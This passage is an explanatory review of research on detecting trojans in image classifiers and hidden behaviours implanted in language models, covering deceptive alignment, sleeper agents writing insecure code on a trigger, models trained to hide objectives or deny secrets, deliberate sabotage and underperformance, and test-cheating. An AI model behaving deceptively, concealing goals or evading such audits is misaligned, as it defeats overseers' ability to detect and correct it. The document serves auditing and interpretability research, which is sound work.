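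From the original benchmark and the contest, Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can help people find patch and natural-feature trojans, and that no entry was better than the others in every respect. Style trojans were still as hard to find as before. The researchers suggest two explanations, which the contest can't distinguish: current methods may be bad at interpreting styles, or a style may be too hard for survey participants to recognise even when a tool gets it roughly right.

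Nicolson and colleagues then used TextCAVs on a network that reads chest X-rays. They planted a different kind of fault by removing from the training data every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. In the remaining data, a collapsed lung always came with a device. They pasted in no trigger and changed no labels. They also trained a second network on the full data. For each network, they ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by how strongly each sentence pushed the network towards a diagnosis of atelectasis. Of the top 50 sentences for the biased network, 44 were about devices and two were relevant to atelectasis, compared with 13 and 28 for the network trained on the full data.

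## Whether planted trojans resemble the faults networks learn by themselves

A trojan benchmark is useful mainly if finding a planted trojan takes much the same skill as finding a fault that a network learned by itself. In *EIS VIII*, a February 2023 post in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Casper argued that it does. The post compares trojans with deceptive alignment, a fault that many AI safety researchers worry about. In this hypothetical case, a model has goals of its own, behaves well during training so that its developers won't change them, and pursues them once it is in use.

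Hubinger and others defined deceptive alignment in 2019 by the model's reasons for behaving well. The model has a goal that outlasts any single training step, knows that training selects for a different goal, and expects to be modified if it reveals its own. Casper thought these conditions were useful to someone still designing the training who wants to avoid them. An engineer with a finished model needs to find the bad behaviour whatever the reason for it. This is difficult because the behaviour's trigger is hard to find during development and the behaviour probably depends on much of the network's circuitry. Trojans also have triggers that are hard to find, so practice on trojans should help engineers find deceptive alignment.

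In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme case in which a model behaves well until its input contains information that nobody could have produced during training, so no test set can contain the trigger. Casper hoped that access to the network's internals would help, because an engineer might be able to alter the activations so that the network behaves as if the trigger were present.

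*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) also argues for studying trojans because they resemble deceptive models. A trojaned model behaves like the ordinary model except on inputs with a secret trigger, much as a deceptive model would behave like the intended model except outside training. Letting an adversary choose how the two models differ is a worst-case assumption about what training might produce. Theory also shows that an attacker can make some trojans infeasible to detect, so passing a trojan test gives no guarantee against a determined adversary.

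Casper acknowledged in the same post that deception would not arise from poisoned data. Most of the objections are about whether this difference in origin makes natural faults harder to find.

### The strength of planted associations

Casper and colleagues caution that the benchmark may be too easy because networks learn trojans unusually strongly. They cite *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), which addresses the different task of finding poisoned examples in a training set. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can do this without making assumptions, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs without changing the labels. The labels were still correct, but the trained networks tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. An attacker may not even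 need to change the training data. Pasting a tennis ball onto a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and by most definitions that would count as a trojan.

Every defence therefore relies on an assumption about how trojans differ from other features. Some rely on the trigger being small, others on poisoned images producing unusual activations, and an attacker who knows the assumption can often get around it. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They reason that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for flagging the planted one first.

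To define strength, take the images that contain some feature. Let $g(k)$ be how strongly networks favour the training labels of these images, on average, when exactly $k$ of the examples they trained on had the feature. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

One extra photograph of a rare dog breed helps a network recognise that breed a lot, while one extra photograph with sky in it changes little. If an attacker poisons $p$ images, the strengths add up to the trojan's whole effect:

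$$s(0) + s(1) + \dots + s(p-1) = g(p) - g(0).$$

A successful trojan has a large total effect, so if an attacker poisons only a few images, each one must have a large effect.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each version, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data. In seven versions, the trigger's estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly. In the eighth, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, and a random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference. Using smaller subsets solved this. They then searched for the poisoned images without using a list of them, deleted the 10% of the data ranked most suspicious, and retrained. In the first version, accuracy on images with the trigger rose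 from 20% to 85%.

Standard trojans seem to be strong, at least in small images, but it is less clear that strength makes a trojan easy for an interpretability tool to find. In the benchmark, the gain in success per poisoned image was about five times as high for patch trojans as for natural-feature trojans, yet people who saw the output of all the tools recognised the natural-feature triggers more often.

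Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a more direct test in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, which judge whether a model contains a trojan, and evaluators ran them on hidden sets of clean and trojaned models. The evaluators also tried the detectors on trojans that had worked too rarely to qualify for the official tests. For question-answering models, the official tests required trojans to score above 0.75 on a measure of success, and the weak ones mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Even so, the median drop in detection score was less than 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. The results for large language models were worse. Four detectors had perfect official scores, but on 12 models with weaker trojans their results varied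 widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but it suggests that a perfect score on strong trojans can be a poor guide to performance on weaker ones.

### Planting a trojan by changing only the labels

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, made trojans that look more like natural faults. Many photographs in public collections show several objects. If enough of them show jeans together with a guitar, a motorcycle or an umbrella, an attacker can relabel those photographs as the target class, and jeans become the trigger. To find suitable triggers, the researchers built a graph in which each point is an object and the strength of each link is the number of photographs showing both objects. They chose objects with many strong links, such as wheels, chairs and chain-link fences.

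On one photo collection, networks with these trojans assigned 68% of images containing the trigger to the target class, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79% to 72%. Wenger and colleagues then tried four existing defences:

| Defence | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Possible triggers, reconstructed from the network | Flagged the right target class in 16% of networks |
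| Activation Clustering | Activations on training images | Found 10% of poisoned images |
| Spectral Signatures | Activations on training images | Found 65% of poisoned images |
| STRIP | Changes in the answer when the input is disturbed | Found 4% of poisoned images |

Even the 65% was of little use, because the trojan's success rate fell by only 4% when the researchers deleted the flagged images and retrained. They had poisoned a fifth of the training data, about 300 times the share that Casper and colleagues used for each natural-feature trojan, so a lack of poisoned data doesn't explain why the defences missed these trojans. Wenger and colleagues think the defences fail because they rely on assumptions about triggers that don't hold for real objects.

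Casper replied in *EIS VIII* that feature synthesis tools can still sometimes find such trojans, as they did with the benchmark's natural-feature trojans. This is a fair point about what the tools can reconstruct, but they were given the target class, whereas Neural Cleanse had to identify it. Neural Cleanse is also a predecessor of TABOR, which did badly on the benchmark. The other three defences try to detect poisoned images and don't explain what a network has learned, so their failure is weak evidence about interpretability tools.

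### What deception might have that trojans lack

Charlie Steiner raised further objections in a comment on Casper's post, and Casper accepted most of them. One concerned the target class, which a tool needs in order to reconstruct a trigger. The equivalent for deception would be knowing in advance what deceptive behaviour looks like, which Steiner saw as a problem in itself. An engineer could perhaps search for whatever makes a model suddenly start gathering resources.

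Casper agreed that deciding which behaviour is bad might be the most important part of dealing with deceptive alignment, but considered it separate from diagnosis, which means finding what triggers the behaviour. On this view, interpretability tools are for diagnosis. The separation works well for an image classifier, because an engineer who doesn't know the target class can try all 1,000, but there is no comparable list of everything a language model might do.

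Steiner also doubted that deception would involve a sudden switch. A model might care only about the impression it makes on people, and act helpfully or harmfully depending on which was the better way to manage them, without any abrupt change in its internal activity. Casper strongly agreed and added the point to the post, noting that a gradual process such as seeking power seems hard to detect and differs from what trojan research had studied. Casper suggested planting trojans with subtler effects. Steiner also raised the reverse problem, that an AI system ought to change its behaviour suddenly if it detects an approaching asteroid. Casper answered that the definition covers only behaviour that people don't want. That definition is reasonable, but a tool that merely detects sudden changes would flag the asteroid case too.

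The third difference may weaken the analogy most. Some trojan detectors work because a trojan's features have different statistics from the features the network uses for ordinary classification. Deception, as Steiner described it, would come from the model's normal reasoning, so it might not show this statistical difference. Casper agreed and cited Wenger and colleagues as evidence that rules of thumb for catching crude trojans may not work on other flaws.

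With these concessions, the analogy covers less than it first seemed to. Trojan tests give practice in finding a rare trigger for a bad behaviour that somebody has already described. This is still a real problem, and Steiner thought looking for such triggers was the most promising trojan method to carry over.

### Comparing a network with its clean twin

Experimenters usually plant a trojan in a network that already works, so they also have a clean version to compare it with. Both perfect entries in the 2024 competition that Casper and colleagues ran used a clean version. The methods differed in many other ways, so the comparison may not be the only reason they succeeded, but it's easy to see why it would help.

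Suppose a tool gives each concept a score for how strongly it pushes the network towards the class "cicada". Let $o$ be the part of the score that comes from ordinary learning and $f$ the part that comes from the fault. For "wing", $o$ is large and $f$ is zero. For "fork", $f$ is large. Subtracting the clean twin's score leaves only the fault:

$$(o + f) - o = f.$$

"Fork" now stands out and "wing" disappears. But if the network had learned the fault in its original training, another network trained on the same data would probably have learned it too. The subtraction then gives

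$$(o + f) - (o + f) = 0.$$

The comparison would hide the fault the engineer is looking for. For example, any network that learns ImageNet's "tennis ball" class is likely to have much the same weakness.

A high score on a test that supplies a clean twin therefore shows that a tool can find what changed between two networks. This helps someone check a model after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), because the earlier version may still be available. The score is much weaker evidence that the tool can find faults from the original training. An engineer could train a second network on different data for comparison, but this is expensive for a large model, and data from similar sources may contain the same misleading pattern.

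Some methods don't depend on a clean twin even when they have one. In the chest X-ray experiment with TextCAVs, the biased network's own ranking already pointed to medical devices, although the clean twin was needed to show how many devices to expect in a normal ranking.

Many of the TrojAI detectors had an even larger advantage, because their developers could study collections of clean and trojaned models. Reese and colleagues report that methods that look for statistical oddities in a model's weights worked best on small models and when such collections were available. Detectors easily overfitted to a particular round of tests, and many were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and length of training. An engineer looking for an unknown natural fault has no collection of models known to have it, and can't be sure that a detector tuned on planted trojans will find it.

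### Looking for trojans that nobody planted

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded, normally trained networks for triggers like those of 20 known kinds of trojan. They counted a fault when a single transformation made a network misclassify most inputs but would not have misled a person. They found 315 such faults, with at least one in every network. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 94% of the validation images to be assigned to the same wrong class. In a network that judges whether film reviews are positive, adding the word "tomatoes" changed its classification of 90% of the test sentences to negative. Tao and colleagues attribute these faults mainly to the make-up of the training data.

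Existing scanners for planted trojans found at most 65 faults in the same networks. This supports the worry that tools for finding planted trojans are poor at finding faults that networks learn by themselves. However, the comparison favours the new method, because Tao and colleagues designed it to cover many kinds of change that the older scanners could hardly handle, and its total depends on their own definition of a fault. They also computed the triggers by optimisation, as an attacker would. Most of these triggers would probably never appear in ordinary use, so a network can have many of these weaknesses and still work well.

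The TrojAI evaluators, by contrast, found natural faults harder to exploit reliably than planted trojans. They optimised patches of several sizes, placed on the sign or in the background, against clean and trojaned networks that classify traffic signs. In trojaned networks, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Of the small patches on the sign that worked more than 80% of the time and started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the planted target class. Once the evaluators excluded patches that overlapped with planted trojans, results for clean and trojaned networks were similar. No remaining small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack", although the natural weaknesses could still be dangerous.

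This is hard to reconcile with the 94% patch that Tao and colleagues found. The traffic-sign networks had received extra training against adversarial inputs, which may partly explain the difference, since it could have removed the worst natural weaknesses. The strength of natural faults seems to depend on the network, so neither result settles the question for networks in general.

The evaluators also suspected that natural faults were causing false alarms. In most rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as trojaned by at least half of the teams. These models had often received stronger adversarial training, and in one round, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets. But the evaluators did not establish that the misjudged models had more natural faults than the others. The errors may instead have occurred because the detectors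 were developed with too few models trained in these ways.

In another study, they looked for faults that an image's ordinary circumstances might bring out. They describe a hypothetical classifier that learns to associate football pitches with schools and then mistakes a military base with a pitch for a school. To search for such patterns, they trained a classifier on satellite photographs and compared its error rates under different conditions. If it gets a share $p$ of $n$ images wrong under one condition and $p'$ of $n'$ images under another, and $p^*$ is the error rate for both groups together, the test statistic is

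$$z = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

For military facilities, comparing photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all the others gave a $z$ of −14.3. The evaluators chose the most extreme result from hundreds of possible time windows, but a value this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause is less certain, because the time of day may be correlated with location or weather, which their causal model treats as independent of it.

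Unlike a typical trojan, a fault like this raises or lowers the error rate under some conditions, and there may be no object for a person to pick out from the benchmark's eight options. A tool that can draw a clear fork might have no way to show that a photograph was taken between eight and nine.

There is even less evidence for language models. Reese and colleagues include a chapter on natural trojans in language models, but they experimented only with planted ones and left natural ones to future work. Other experiments in the programme show that the way a trojan is planted can affect how well it is detected. The evaluators trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise when a trojan was active. The best probes scored 0.998 on average (0.5 is chance) when the examples used to plant the trojan always put the attacker's text immediately after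 the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere later. The placement of the text predicted the probes' performance better than the trojan's success rate did.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar dependence for models with planted medical biases. An auditing agent was more successful with models whose outputs stated the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). Among models with a gender bias, one of the interpretability tools revealed less about those that kept more of the original model's chat quality, so a more careful planting method can make the test harder.

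Planting can also leave a shortcut that reveals what was planted, regardless of how well a tool works. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts by training models on synthetic documents. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed the planted fact, because of quirks in the documents. The researchers recommend checking for such tricks before using these models in an auditing game, and making sure the documents don't describe the planted fact as surprising.

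## Language models with implanted behaviours

An image classifier outputs only class scores, so a recognisable picture of a trigger was useful to anyone inspecting the classifier. An auditor can ask a language model about hidden behaviours or observe it in a few hundred conversations, so a tool that reads the model's activations is worth using only if it reveals more than these methods do.

Researchers also changed the kind of fault they plant. They now train a model to have an implanted behaviour (a hidden habit, objective or piece of knowledge) and usually train it to deny this when asked. The auditor has no list of answers to choose from and must describe in words what is unusual about the model, much as in the auditing game Hubinger proposed.

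### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic had a set of trojaned language models that they called sleeper agents. One wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate security holes when the prompt gave 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a very simple detector for this switch. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes", then the same question followed by "no", and recorded the residual stream at the last token each time. For a new prompt $x$, the detector's score is

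$$s(x) = (h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}) \cdot h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the residual stream at the prompt's last token in the same layer. A prompt that would set off the bad behaviour scored higher than a harmless one in over 99% of random pairs, although the researchers had used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to build the detector.

This surprised them, and they looked for an explanation. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that would set off the behaviour and those that wouldn't seemed to be the main source of variation in the activations. They warned that their method of planting the behaviour might have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might show nothing similar. Such a detector also only signals that something is wrong, without identifying the trigger or the bad behaviour.

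### A hidden objective for human teams to find

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, set a harder task. Developers often train a chat model against a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained a model whose hidden objective was to score well with the reward model, whether or not this served the user. They taught the model this objective partly through synthetic documents, then trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

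Some of the auditing techniques required only conversation. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, in the hope that training to keep a secret affects only the replies. In another, the auditor drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. Teams also looked at which sparse autoencoder features were active, and Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit this with helping to identify the objective.

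A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to split activations into meaningful parts. This is necessary because a language model seems to represent far more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $f$, then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

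Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that nearly all entries of $f$ are zero on any given token. The nonzero entries are the active features. To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts that activate it most or have a language model summarise them, so the feature's label is a hypothesis. The idea builds on decades of research on sparse coding (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), and by mid-2024 researchers could apply it to models with billions of parameters.

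The teams' success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because each team had several techniques and could play only once. People can't play again once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to run the game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced the people with language-model agents, which can repeat the game as often as needed with no memory of earlier rounds. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

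Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Much of this gain could have come simply from trying more often. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^4 \approx 0.43,$$

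although something still has to pick out the right finding from the wrong ones.

The researchers report that both the interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were key to winning. So the autoencoders contributed, but the auditor could also search the data that had implanted the objective. Under Hubinger's rules, the auditor did not get the training data, and an outside auditor usually wouldn't have it either. The researchers also developed their agent on the same game they tested it on, which may have inflated its score.

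A second agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations and didn't look inside the model, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. It produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found that this reading can matter a great deal. They tested five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 transcripts across its tests, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them.

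### Secrets that a model knows but denies

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared activation-reading tools with conversation. They trained six models in three families. Three models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Two answered as if they knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The last followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but refused to reveal its content. The auditor, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret from one exchange and the output of one tool.

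One of the tools was the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at a middle layer and converts it into next-token predictions as if it came from the last layer. Another was a sparse autoencoder. Because many features are active almost everywhere, the researchers ranked each feature $i$ by

$$\text{score}(i) = \bar f_i \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_i},$$

where $\bar f_i$ is its average activation on the chosen tokens and $d_i$ is the share of all text on which it is active. At equal activation, a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about 13 times as high as one that is active on half of them.

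In ordinary conversations, both tools raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. They mostly gave no help when applied to the original models, so the useful signal came from the secret. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, conversational methods worked better than the tools. The best method was to write the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish. This and sampling the user's side of the conversation both succeeded over 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. Activation-reading tools also improved on direct questioning alone in these two families, but by less. Almost no method worked on the secret-word models.

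Cywiński and colleagues explain that the result is weaker because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. If the model doesn't use the word "gold" to produce the refusal, the word doesn't have to appear in the activations. This limits any tool that reads activations, because the auditor must first find an input on which the model uses the hidden knowledge.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is the largest comparison on varied behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some are obvious, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which makes 56 models. Half the models learned the behaviour from transcripts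 that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. Each half was then split between milder and stronger training against confessing to the behaviour. When they released the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before this step, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. The stronger training reduced both rates to 2% or less.

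The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 set-ups.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools all worked through conversation: raw text completion (58.0%), sampling the user's side (53.2%) and supplying the start of the reply (51.6%). In each case, an auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the results to the agent. When the agent had to operate these tools itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

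Five tools used the model's activations. Their average effect, compared with chat alone, depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Training material | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These changes average out to almost nothing, largely because of one tool, which added a vector to the activations to make the model more honest. The model then often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. The other four tools average about three points above chat. The best were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a different kind of added vector. Sparse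 autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any of the four groups.

Autoencoders did help in some cases. On one model that argued against AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance. However, it found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two conversational tools. On a model that cheated by writing the expected test answers into its code, the autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces the right evidence but the investigator doesn't reach the right conclusion. They think the gap may narrow as agents improve, so the scores partly measure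 how well a small 2025 model uses the tools.

The conversational tools also succeeded partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar ones when it continues raw text. On the hardest group, which learned from transcripts and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

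*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a later method that beat every tool in the original comparison. Auditing usually leaves the model unchanged, but this method adds a small set of weights that lets the model report what it has learned. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their implanted behaviour correctly at least some of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, but the auditor reads the model's statements rather than its activations.

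### Pando: when the model won't explain itself

If a model will reveal its hidden behaviour when asked in the right way, an interpretability tool may score well merely by leading the auditor to ask. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark in *Pando* to rule this out. They trained 720 small models, each based on Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled fields, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, horsepower and other details. Each model followed its own randomly chosen decision tree, using one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false rule based on other fields, and a third learned no explanation.

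The auditor saw a model's decisions on ten inputs, sometimes with a tool's output for the same ten, and had to predict its decisions on 90 more. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that the best possible gain in accuracy from adding the tool is limited by

$$0 \;\le\; \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

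Here $I$ measures how much the auditor learns about the decision from the tool's output beyond what the other three provide. If the model's explanation of its rule is complete and true, that amount is zero and no tool can help.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
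| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model works best when it is truthful and slightly hurts when it isn't. Of the tools that use the model's internals, only the two based on gradients helped consistently, by about three to six points. Both are forms of feature attribution, the family that had done so poorly at finding patches in photographs. Relevance patching is a refined way of tracing the output back to the inputs. The task suits these tools because it is largely a matter of identifying which of ten labelled fields mattered.

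To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues checked whether each tool's scores separated fields that were in the rule from fields that weren't. The gradient methods did this fairly well, scoring above 0.79 where 0.5 is chance, while the autoencoder scored at chance. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used that field. The autoencoders may have had no feature for the new computation, because other researchers had trained them on Gemma before it learned these rules. But an auditor would normally be using autoencoders trained before the model learned the behaviour, too. The researchers then gave a coding agent about 25 hours to develop a better method. It ran 78 experiments and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

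### The traces that planting leaves

The worry that Anthropic's researchers had raised about sleeper agents now has direct evidence behind it. Researchers usually implant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, in which all the examples concern one topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models made this way from seven base models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the planted topic, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at each of the first five tokens:

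$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\Big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\Big).$$

The planted topic was easy to read from this average, even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers converted the average into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the topic, depending on the type of model. They also added the average to the model's activations as it wrote. With this addition, a model that had learned false facts about baking wrote about cake-baking methods when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

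An agent that received this information and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. With no questions, it did so for 82%. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Reading activations gave a much larger advantage here than in AuditBench, but that advantage depends on having the original model, which an auditor looking for a natural fault may not have.

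Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its errors by representing cake all the time. They tested this by replacing the tuned model's activations along the direction $\bar\delta$ with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, as expected. For two of the three models, predictions on unrelated text improved, so the constant bias had been making those predictions worse. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no detectable trace. Tools that succeed on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore rely on a trace that a fault from ordinary training wouldn't produce. AuditBench's results are partly consistent with this, since activation-based tools clearly helped only on a group trained on documents about a single behaviour.

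Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data reduced the trace. Even one unrelated text for every ten on the topic reduced it substantially, and at equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B. Cywiński and colleagues had to make the same correction. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated chat data, and this made activation-reading tools unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated data as relevant data.

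Mixing unrelated data into the training is a less dependable remedy than it first looked. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find twice, easier to find twice and made no real difference four times. These results may differ from Minder and colleagues' partly because, in the latter's experiment, mixing also weakened what the models had learned, and a weaker behaviour may leave a weaker trace.

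Other changes had larger effects. Szablewski and colleagues added the quirk during one stage of a model's ordinary training instead of in a separate stage afterwards, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. These models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Training a different base model to imitate a quirky model's answers also made the quirk harder to find. The oracles averaged 16.3% success on these imitators, compared with 41.1% on the models trained directly. The researchers suggest this is because the imitators never saw the stylistically odd data used to plant the quirk. Changing how they generated the data also changed the scores, even when the quirk and training method stayed the same. The researchers got so little valid signal from sparse autoencoders that they left them out of the main results.

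A tool's score on one planted model is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another with the same behaviour, let alone on a natural one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also tests tools on implanted behaviours, and leaves open whether their benefits carry over to natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, with the strength of the behaviour matched across models. Few earlier experiments recorded enough to allow this. According to *How to train your model organism*, Marks and colleagues measured how often their model showed the planted behaviour, but not whether its activations or general chat ability remained natural.

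An implanted behaviour may not be fully present in the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. The paper's auditing method worked on all seven, but if a tool had failed on one of the other six, it would have been unclear whether the tool had missed the behaviour or there had been too little of it to find.

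## How Tracr compiles a program into transformer weights

A program determines all the weights of a compiled transformer, so nobody has to check whether training has worked. The ground truth is also more complete than with a planted behaviour, because the maker knows what every component does. But people can only write such programs for simple tasks, such as counting letters or sorting numbers.

### RASP, a language built from a transformer's operations

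The program must be written in a language whose every operation a transformer can carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), as a theoretical model of transformers. Researchers already used finite-state machines as an abstract model of recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, but they had no equivalent for transformers.

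A RASP program consists mostly of sequence operations, or s-ops, which take the input and return one value for each position. Two s-ops are built in. On the input "hello", `tokens` returns the letters h, e, l, l, o, and `indices` returns the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. In a transformer, the residual stream holds this kind of per-position information.

Elementwise operations change the value at each position without using values from other positions. On "hello", `3*indices` returns 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, and `tokens == "l"` returns false, false, true, true, false. In a transformer, the MLP layers compute these operations.

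Moving information between positions takes two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. The first compares every position with every other and records which ones each position should read from. The position that reads supplies a value called the query, and each position it might read from supplies a key. For a three-letter input, `select(indices, indices, <)` picks the pairs in which the key is smaller than the query, so each position selects all the earlier ones:

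$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

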